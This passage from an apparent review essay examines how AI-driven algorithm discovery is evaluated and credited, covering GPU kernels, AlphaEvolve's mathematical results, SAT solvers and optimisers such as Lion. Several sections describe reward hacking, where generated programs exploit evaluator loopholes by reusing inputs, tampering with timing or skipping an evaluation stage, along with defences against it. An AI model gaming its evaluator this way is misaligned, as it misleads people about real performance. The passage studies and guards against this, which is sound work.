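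The weak baseline, not cheating, caused most of that drop. The faster mode alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the new inputs alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. Some kernels that failed on the new inputs had ordinary numerical errors. GPT-5.5 also achieved a real average speedup of 1.63 on the middle level of difficulty when all programs used a less precise number format, for which PyTorch is already fast by default. Each model had only five independent attempts per problem and no feedback, so the study doesn't show what a long search could achieve or exploit.

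Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied much stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted. They varied the size and precision of the inputs, repeated runs to see whether the results changed, and added invalid values. The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Standard | Kernels that fail |
|---|---|
| At least one violation of any kind | 62.1% |
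| A failure that no allowance for rounding could excuse | 39.5% |
| The same, without the test for invalid and infinite values | 8.7% |

In most of the failures in the second row, the kernel returned an ordinary number where PyTorch would return an infinity or a marker for an invalid result. Shah and Shrestha reject the objection that the kernel was never meant for such inputs, because it was supposed to replace a particular PyTorch operation and because hiding an invalid value can silently corrupt the training of a neural network. These failures may be ordinary bugs, so the percentages don't measure how common deliberate-looking exploits are. The percentages also come from a single collection of kernels.

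The usual tests miss many bugs because they cover a narrow range of inputs. KernelBench, for instance, tests each kernel on five random inputs of one size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that a kernel can pass at that size and fail at others, for example because it handles the last few elements incorrectly. The study tested 24 kernels on varied inputs. This method caught all nine kernels with deliberate errors and accepted all 15 correct ones, but nine planted errors are weak evidence of how many real errors it would miss.

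### Designing the evaluator

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used code evolution for problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and balancing load between machines. They argue that these problems suit AI-driven research because anyone can run a new algorithm and measure whether it is faster. In their list of common failures, they distinguish overfitting from reward hacking, their term for exploiting loopholes in the evaluator.

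They recommend testing on varied workloads, including unusual ones, to guard against overfitting. One task they studied was finishing jobs on cheap cloud computers that may become unavailable at any time. When they evolved a policy on only one pattern of availability, it did worse on other patterns.

To guard against reward hacking, they advise combining several measurements, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding tests designed to break the program. In one of their experiments, programs meant to detect failures in a group of AI agents got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

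Cheng and colleagues also want evaluators to reproduce the behaviour that matters in the real system. Since realistic tests are slow, they suggest an evaluation cascade that tests programs first with a rough cost model, then in a simulator, and finally on the real system. A program that exploits an error in the simulator may then fail on the real system.

GenDB-V shows that test workloads need to vary in the properties that an algorithm could exploit. Its engines were tested on 22 queries and several parameter values, but always with the rows in dbgen's original order. Deleting or inserting a few rows would have tested query 18 better than adding many more parameter values. An engine's speed on a given workload is easy to measure, but it is hard to choose workloads that represent future use, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that systems problems are easy to evaluate is only partly right.

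Kernel evaluators also need protection against tampering. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to new memory addresses for each timed run, check that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and have a language model read the code. People review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still appear. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes similar protections in its rules. The submitted kernel must do the calculation itself, on the intended chip, and the evaluator must keep control of the measurement.

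### What physical and theoretical limits can rule out

Some results are suspicious before anyone reads the code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports early speedups of more than 1,000 times, which turned out to depend on an evaluator that reused its inputs. A physical limit gives a more precise warning than a general sense that a number is too good. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible running time of a kernel as

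$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right),$$

using the chip's highest possible speeds. One of their examples is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. The kernel has to move 126 MB, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 8 TB per second. It also has to do about 427 operations per byte, or 54 billion in total, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit. If a kernel appears to run faster, Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and their calculation.

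The calculation can be wrong because it considers only the size of the data. For example, a kernel may legitimately skip some of the work if many values are repeated. A false result can also stay within the limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum, so a further, fake tenfold speedup wouldn't have crossed the limit.

Mathematical limits can also reveal errors in an evaluator. Agarwal's upper bound for the 26-circle problem is 2.7169, so an evaluator that reports 2.8 must have accepted an invalid packing or added the radii incorrectly.

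A calculated limit on speed applies only to programs that do the work it assumes. Neumann's calculation ruled out a 22-fold speedup for an engine that reads all the data, but GenDB-V's engines could exceed the limit by building indexes in advance and reading much less. Neumann could tell from the calculation that the engines were skipping some of the usual work, and learned from the code where that work was done instead. The plain-column engines had smaller speedups that seemed plausible, so the calculation gave no reason to suspect them. Neumann found the formula for dbgen's row numbers only by reading their code.

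## What deserves credit for a discovery

People can credit a genuine result to the wrong cause. If AlphaEvolve sets a mathematical record, the reason may be its evolutionary search, the language model, a hint in the prompt, the way a mathematician formulated the problem, or a technique from an earlier paper. The record is equally valid in each case, but a team that wrongly credits the search will spend its effort improving the search.

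Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. They reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Gideoni and colleagues point out that these discoveries alone don't show that AlphaEvolve's search method is good, because simpler methods might have made them too.

### Nine problems at $20 each

To find out, Gideoni and colleagues gave three methods $20 for each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. AlphaEvolve itself isn't publicly available as code, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. They compared it with two much simpler methods:

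- Random sampling sends the model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more, and so on for ten rounds. Each new prompt contains three programs from the previous round, drawn at random from those that ran without errors.

Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it builds the next prompt, so both lack the selection step that is supposed to drive evolution.

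| Problem (and which direction is better) | Earlier record, as listed | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.519 | 1.535 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8795 | 0.8739 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
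| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3812 | 0.3811 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 | 1.1237 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 | 0.0334 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
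| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.632 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three, so the two methods were about equally good. Random sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because the comparison already cost more than $70 a problem, and a luckier run could have changed several of these results. The experiment gives no evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helped at this budget.

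The comparison doesn't show that $20 of sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. Sequential sampling beat the listed earlier record on only four problems. The largest gap is in the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the cheap methods reached at most 438, far below what mathematicians already had. Nobody outside Google knows AlphaEvolve's budget, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to its search.

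The evaluator may also have contributed. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and had AlphaEvolve reduce the total overlap. Two spheres whose centres are a distance $d < 2$ apart incur a penalty of $2-d$, and an arrangement with practically no penalty can be turned into an exact solution. This score improves as the search nears a valid arrangement, whereas a score that only counts the spheres in valid arrangements does not reflect that progress.

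Simple sampling also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming contest problems that ask for good heuristics, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, with 50 programs each. On ten Kaggle competitions, sequential sampling beat the research agent AIDE on six, but random sampling matched or beat it on only two. Both simple methods needed an extra step there, in which the model read the error messages and repaired its programs. (In the scaffold experiment described earlier, random sampling and ShinkaEvolve were level.)

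### Larger budgets and stronger models

An elaborate search might need more than $20 to show its value. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) spent hundreds of dollars per problem. Their agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The full agent combined the theorem prover AlphaProof with an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't score unfinished ones. Cheaper language models therefore ranked unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they were, and the system turned the rankings into ratings like those used in chess.

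The full agent solved nine of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine to a basic agent, in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on most of the others.

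The comparison favoured the full agent because it used only the nine problems that agent had already solved, perhaps partly by luck. The basic agent wasn't tested on the other 344, which makes its success on all nine more impressive. But it learns from its errors, so it is closer to sequential than to random sampling, and the result doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary.

The language model clearly deserves some of the credit. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with smaller models, and AlphaProof on its own solved none either. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned the project, they chose the full agent because simpler ones did poorly on competition problems. By the time they compared the agents, language models had improved so much that most of the full agent's extra components were no longer worth their cost.

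A stronger model isn't always better value. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheaper one needed about twice as many calls, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. It couldn't find the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets, a harder problem.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the model the record to beat. It also suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task.

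Six runs are weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference, four successes among six runs would still include all three expert runs one time in five. But the same prompt also lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, and such hints may not help a method that makes different mistakes. A comparison that gives every method the same prompt can therefore still be unfair if the prompt was tuned for one of them.

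Georgiev and colleagues saw a larger effect with Nikodym sets in a plane of $q^2$ points, where smaller sets are better. When $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets with about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets only about $q \log q$ points smaller than the whole plane, a much smaller reduction than $q^{3/2}$ when $q$ is large. The researchers then told it that the better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. Its results improved immediately, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. The hint may have helped the model recall published work, or it may only have kept the search from stopping at larger sets.

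They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. They observed this in their own work, not in a controlled experiment, but with 67 problems they had many chances to notice it.

### How people formulate the problem

A search can only find what its formulation allows, as the uncertainty inequality shows. For a function $f$ with Fourier transform $\hat f$, let $A(f)$ be the smallest distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. The problem asks for the largest constant $C$ such that

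$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

for every symmetric $f$ with $f(0) \le 0$ and $\hat f(0) \le 0$. Any particular function gives an upper bound on $C$. In 2017 Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger used functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2}, \qquad f(0)=0,$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials. Such a function is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is simply $A(f)^2$. Their best coefficients gave 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and reached 0.3521, as did all three $20 methods.

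Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand. They let the sum run to $n=7$, and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods now reached 0.3482. The new family contains the old one, since the extra coefficients can be zero, so its best bound can't be worse:

$$\min_{f \in F_8} A(f)^2 \;\le\; \min_{f \in F_4} A(f)^2,$$

where the subscript is the number of coefficients. The change of family lowered the bound by 0.0039, while search within the old family had lowered it by 0.0002.

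By contrast, restricting the formulation limited every method's score. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods reached only 2.514 instead of about 2.636. For the second autocorrelation inequality, which people usually approach with step functions, allowing only ten steps limited every method to about 0.868.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. This is convincing for the uncertainty inequality, where a few coefficients determine the function and any competent optimiser will find good values. It is less convincing for the kissing number or for sums and differences of sets, where the simple methods fell well short of known solutions and so hadn't exhausted the space they were searching.

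More search and a larger search space can also improve a result together. AlphaEvolve's first result on the second autocorrelation inequality was 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which follow the slope of the score. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. The longer run also used gradient methods, along with some heuristics, and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. They expect more steps to improve the bound further.

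### Code that people supply

The most direct kind of help is working code. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$, and the aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by $n$. The record was a set of 128 numbers for $n=6166$, which gives $128^2/6166 \approx 2.657$. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it unaided. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical algebraic construction, and it reached 2.639. Both contributions were necessary, because AlphaEvolve had failed without the Singer code, and that code was available to everyone before AlphaEvolve used it to beat the record.

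After being told about a known optimisation method, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound for the first autocorrelation inequality to 1.5032. The mathematician Damek Davis later tried to improve on that bound with various other optimisation methods and failed. This is some of the best evidence that AlphaEvolve's search added something standard tools would not easily have supplied.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, studied the effect of supplied code more systematically, first estimating how much each part of a prompt influenced the programs that six open language models wrote. The example code and the short instruction to refine it or try something new generally had the most influence, while the example program's score had little. Per token, the code mattered between 3 and 12 times as much as the score. A language model that mostly imitates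 the example code, and is little affected by its score, would depend heavily on which code people supply.

Huang and colleagues then built a deliberately simple search that keeps only its best program. At every tenth step, it asks the language model to refine one of five established algorithms instead of that program. For the BBOB functions, these included CMA-ES, differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation. They compared the search with six other systems, including EoH, LLaMEA and ShinkaEvolve, on two benchmark suites and with three language models. It had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of suite and model.

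The competing systems started with only a random search as their example, so the comparison mainly measures the value of starting with good code. The comparison with LLaMEA is the most informative because the new method is essentially LLaMEA with supplied algorithms. On BBOB, the supplied code raised the average score, relative to the best method on each function, from 0.73 to 0.89 with one language model and from 0.78 to 0.96 with another, but made almost no difference with the third.

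Removing the best of the five supplied algorithms made the results much worse. The search also deserves some credit, because the method did worse both when it used the supplied code only at the start and when it only refined the supplied algorithms. Anyone who credits such a system with a new optimiser should therefore compare the optimiser with the code people supplied, as well as with random search.

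### Checking the earlier literature

The records in the table above came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and the one for the uncertainty inequality was out of date. Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller history:

| Result | Functions used | Upper bound on $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and co-workers, 2017 | Four Hermite terms | 0.3523 |
| AlphaEvolve and the three $20 methods | Four Hermite terms | 0.3521 |
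| Gideoni and colleagues' reformulation | Eight Hermite terms | 0.3482 |
| An earlier paper that the list had missed | Laguerre polynomials with chosen roots | 0.32831 |
| AlphaEvolve, second attempt | Laguerre polynomials with 12 chosen double roots | 0.3216 |
| Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves, announced but unpublished | | 0.3102 |

Neither 0.3521 nor 0.3482 was a new record. The experiment by Gideoni and colleagues is still a valid comparison of methods. The better bounds support their point about formulation, because the largest improvements came from a different family of functions. At a double root, a function touches zero without crossing it. A search that chooses where these roots lie can keep the function from becoming negative again far from zero.

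An earlier result can be harder to recognise inside a new construction. AlphaEvolve found a small Kakeya set (a set containing a line in every direction) in a four-dimensional space over a finite number system. On closer inspection, Georgiev and colleagues saw that outside a three-dimensional part of the space, the set was identical to a published construction, apart from trivial changes of variable. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it may have been in the language model's training data. Their comparison is much like the component analysis that critics applied to the grey wolf optimiser.

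The same uncertainty affects counts of solved problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that examined 700 Erdős problems labelled open in an online database and reported 13 successes. Some of these were answers the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. So 13 out of 700 isn't the rate at which the system proves new theorems. Finding a forgotten answer is useful, but credit for the proof belongs to whoever published it.

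Language models also make the opposite mistake of treating nonexistent theorems as established results. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agents did this in some of their failed attempts, and Lean rejected the proofs because they relied on unproved theorems. A proof can also be for a different problem from the one intended. The full agent solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

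A reader can divide the credit only if the researchers publish enough detail. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

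AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues described it as an improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, the best previously known "in this setting". However, mathematicians had known for more than 50 years how to do it with 48 or fewer multiplications in another setting.

The schoolbook method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries of the result. Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications.

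A year before Strassen, Shmuel Winograd had published a different trick. Each entry of the result combines a row $a$ with a column $b$, and

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2+a_3b_3+a_4b_4 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)+(a_3+b_4)(a_4+b_3)-a_1a_2-a_3a_4-b_1b_2-b_3b_4.$$

The first two products are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32 multiplications. The products $a_1a_2$ and $a_3a_4$ depend only on the row, so the four rows need eight more, and the four columns need another eight, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

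Winograd's formula works only if $a_2b_2 = b_2a_2$, which is true of ordinary numbers, including complex ones, but generally not of matrices. The formula therefore fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, and working on blocks is how such schemes save the most work for large matrices. Neither Strassen's method nor AlphaEvolve's requires the entries to commute. Applied recursively, five levels deep, to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Strassen's method takes $49^5$ multiplications and AlphaEvolve's takes $48^5$, about 10% fewer.

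| Method | Multiplications | Number system | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any in which $ab=ba$ | No |
| Strassen, 1969, used twice | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Any in which $ab=ba$ and division by 2 is possible | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Binary arithmetic | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had beaten Strassen's 49 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where $1+1=0$. AlphaEvolve therefore deserves credit for finding the first scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications that works on blocks and over the complex numbers.

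People also contributed to this result. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a minimal program for finding multiplication schemes by gradient methods. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote much of it, including the starting values, the optimiser and the function to be minimised. The improved program then found the schemes. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the developers also occasionally added their own ideas to the code, which helped.

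AlphaEvolve's scheme has complex coefficients, so it turns real matrices into complex ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. It therefore saved nothing on real matrices of any practical size. In June 2025, a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into an equivalent scheme that also uses 48 multiplications but has only rational coefficients. The new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2, which includes the real numbers but not arithmetic modulo 2.

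## Discovered algorithms tested on new problems

AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme works on all matrices, but most discovered algorithms come with no such guarantee, so researchers have to test them on new problems. Some tests stay close to the development data, for example by using new instances from the same source, while others use new tasks or much larger models. An algorithm that still works on a new problem may no longer beat older methods, in which case it isn't an advance on that problem.

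### New instances of the same kind

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check, for example, that two circuits do the same thing. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite parts of ModSAT, a solver they had built from the classic solver MiniSat. They had divided ModSAT into separate functions so that the model could change one without breaking the rest. The model could change seven functions, including the one that controls when the solver abandons a line of search and starts again.

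AutoModSAT, a system by Sun and colleagues, produced a separate solver for each of 11 datasets, using up to 50 attempts per dataset. The abstract reports a 40% improvement over ModSAT and 30% over the best existing solvers, but those figures come from the same instances that guided the search. For five families of problems, Sun and colleagues also ran the finished solvers on 19 to 100 unseen instances. The table shows how much AutoModSAT lowered the average running time on these, counting each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds.

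| Family | Gain over ModSAT, search instances | Gain over ModSAT, unseen instances | Lead over best rival, unseen instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social golfer | 8% | 15% | 2% |
| Argumentation | 31% | 21% | 5% |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| Minesweeper | 20% | 19% | 7% |
| Knight's tour | 11% | 11% | 3% |

The gain over ModSAT averages about 30% on both sets of instances, so there is no sign of benchmark overfitting in these five families. AutoModSAT also beat all seven solvers in the comparison, including automatically tuned versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL, two of the best existing solvers, though its lead over the next-best solver was small in four of the five families. One of the most striking results could not be tested this way because there were no further instances. It came from a dataset about assigning a processor's registers to variables, where AutoModSAT solved 18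 of 20 instances and ModSAT about six.

Sun and colleagues then ran each of the 11 solvers on the other ten datasets, for a total of 110 transfers. By the published scores, 49 of these beat the unmodified ModSAT and 61 did worse. Only ten beat all seven comparison solvers, some by less than 1%. That is a demanding standard, because three of the seven had parameters tuned for the dataset being tested. But transfers to the register dataset failed badly. The solvers evolved for other problems solved between zero and three of its 20 instances, fewer than the unmodified ModSAT.

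Sun and colleagues conclude that very few of the heuristics work well on other families. They cite the solver for Hamiltonian cycles as one with broader use, but it beat ModSAT on only five of the ten other datasets. On industrial circuits, its score was more than three times as bad as ModSAT's.

None of these failures involved wrong answers. Separate programs check the solver's solution when it finds a formula satisfiable and its proof when it finds one unsatisfiable, so a badly chosen heuristic only makes the solver slower.

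Specialised solvers can still be worth having, because the language model costs little. One search with DeepSeek-V3 uses about ten million tokens, which cost $3 to $11 at list prices. Running the solvers costs extra. But an existing solver may need only a simple adjustment. On Zamkeller, a dataset of number puzzles, switching off one option in Kissat improved its score from 2,230 to 496, while AutoModSAT reached only 2,053. AutoModSAT couldn't have found this improvement, because its seven functions don't control that kind of option.

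### More variables

Van Stein and Bäck used LLaMEA to evolve optimisers on BBOB functions with five variables, then tested the best ones on the same functions with ten and twenty. ERADS QuantumFluxUltraRefined, which had beaten ordinary CMA-ES with five variables, did not generalise well to the larger sizes. Two other evolved optimisers progressed faster than even the tuned CMA-ES for the first 2,000 evaluations. But by about 10,000 evaluations, ordinary CMA-ES was clearly ahead of all the evolved optimisers, mainly because it did better on two very hard functions. The abstract calls them "competitive" at these sizes, which describes the early part of the runs better than the end.

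The tuned CMA-ES, also selected for its results with five variables, lost its lead too, doing worse than default CMA-ES with ten and twenty variables. So the problem is not limited to code written by a language model. Any method picked for its score at one problem size may contain constants that suit only that size. For instance, ERADS always keeps a population of 50 solutions and the tuned CMA-ES starts with 20, while default CMA-ES adjusts its population to the number of variables. This may partly explain why default CMA-ES did better on larger problems.

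Van Stein and Bäck say they never expected an algorithm generated for five variables to scale. They wanted to show that a language model could produce a superior algorithm for one specific setting, and ERADS supports that claim if it is compared with ordinary CMA-ES. Anyone who needs an optimiser for problems of several sizes could include those sizes in the evaluator, as Georgiev and colleagues did in their generalizer mode.

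### New chips and new applications

A GPU kernel usually has settings, such as the number of threads that work together, that affect its speed but not its result. The best settings depend on the chip, so programmers use an auto-tuner, a program that tries many combinations. In *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven (2026) used LLaMEA to write search methods for an auto-tuner called Kernel Tuner. They worked with four applications, which process radio signals from space, filter images, simulate heat in a processor and multiply matrices. Each has between about 4,000 and 350,000 valid combinations of settings. The researchers guided LLaMEA with results from three GPU models and kept three others for testing.

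Willemsen and colleagues score a method 0 if it is no better than random search and 1 if it finds the best settings immediately. The two best generated methods beat a genetic algorithm, the strongest of three hand-designed rivals, by 0.126, or roughly 30%. This comparison is fairer than most because the genetic algorithm and a second rival, simulated annealing, had been through seven days of automatic tuning on the same problems that guided the generation. The third rival, a version of differential evolution from another auto-tuner, was not tuned.

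The abstract gives a larger figure, an average improvement of 72.4%. Much of that comes from comparisons with the two weaker rivals. The figure also combines results from all six GPUs, so it doesn't measure performance on new chips alone. Based on the results for each chip, Willemsen and colleagues report that the methods generalised well to the three new GPUs. But the training and test sets contain the same four applications, so these results can't show how the methods would do on a new application.

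Willemsen and colleagues tested transfer between applications by generating two methods for each of four applications and running all eight on all four. Five of the eight did better on their own application than the methods generated for the other applications did on average. The abstract reports a 30.7% benefit from application-specific information, but that figure covers only these five. Over all eight, the benefit is about 13%. On the heat simulation, methods generated for other applications averaged 0.538, while the two generated for it scored 0.493 and 0.404. Specialisation therefore helped less reliably than the abstract suggests, and the methods transferred better between applications.

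One of the two best methods is called AdaptiveTabuGreyWolf. For each setting, it randomly either copies the value from one of the three best solutions or keeps the current value. This keeps the grey wolf optimiser's three leaders but not the formula that caused its centre bias. The method also avoids recently tried combinations and, like simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse one. Kernel Tuner now includes the best generated methods, so its users can test them on other applications.

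### New tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience, and people have designed almost all such rules by hand. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind presented a learning rule called DiscoRL in *Nature*. A machine had found it by training many agents on 57 Atari video games and adjusting the rule so that they learned better. The rule is a neural network, so people can't read it the way they can read an evolved program.

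DiscoRL beat all existing rules on the Atari games, but those were its development data. It also beat the established rules on ProcGen, a more informative test because its 16 games were not used in the discovery. The researchers then found a second version using 103 environments from three collections. It did better than the first on tasks new to both, which suggests that more varied development data had made the rule more general. All of these tasks were games or simulations, so the results don't show how well the rule would work on a physical robot, for example.

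### Larger models and better-tuned rivals

Lion is a discovered algorithm with a longer record. Google researchers found it in 2023 by evolving short programs, without a language model, and reported that it outperformed the standard Adam optimiser on a wide range of tasks. Optimisers of this kind adjust the parameters of a neural network during training. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, changes each parameter $w$ by the rule

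$$w^{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w,$$

where $m$ is a running average of the slope of the error, $v$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ controls the weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lion's rule is

$$w^{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta m + (1-\beta)g\big) - \eta\lambda w,$$

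where $g$ is the current slope and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. Lion uses only the sign of the combined slope, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. It doesn't need $v$, which saves memory.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared Lion and nine newer or less common optimisers with AdamW on language models. They tuned each one separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. The optimisers needed very different settings. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value would handicap one of them. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Several newer optimisers had been described as twice as fast as AdamW, and Wen and colleagues attribute many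 such claims to weak baselines.

When Wen and colleagues tuned Lion and AdamW equally, the two performed similarly. Lion needed at most 5% more data than AdamW to reach the same error, and sometimes slightly less. Its disadvantage grew as the models grew from 130 million to 520 million parameters, and they did not include it in their largest tests, which used models with 1.2 billion parameters. Lion works on language models and saves memory, but this comparison gives no reason to expect faster training.

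The fastest optimisers in the study were all designed by people, and their lead over AdamW also shrank as models grew. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. From these results, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon, one of the leaders, would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters and a standard amount of data.

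Other studies are more favourable to Muon. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10–15% less data than AdamW on models with up to 4 billion parameters, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon also kept a lead over AdamW with tuned learning rates, at least on models with 60 million parameters. A modest lead over AdamW is therefore possible, but there is better evidence that Muon has one than that the machine-discovered Lion does.

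### Algorithms in production

By May 2025, Google's data centres had used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues reported that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The difference between these figures is easy to explain. If a kernel takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total time falls by

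$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of the training time, which implies that the kernel originally took about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel could therefore have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of up to 32.5% for another kernel, which computes a step in language models called attention.

The list of deployed results had grown by May 2026. Novikov and colleagues reported that an evolved heuristic had cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage beyond what users ask it to write. Google's next generation of AI chips includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed. Outside Google, FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. Their update gives no new figure for the scheduling rule.

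Deployment is a strong test of usefulness on one workload, because the jobs are real and did not exist when AlphaEvolve developed the rule. Live operation also includes problems that a simulator may leave out, such as delays and broken machines. A long deployment tests the rule against gradual changes in the workload. The company also pays for the computers, so it has a good reason to remove a rule that stops helping.

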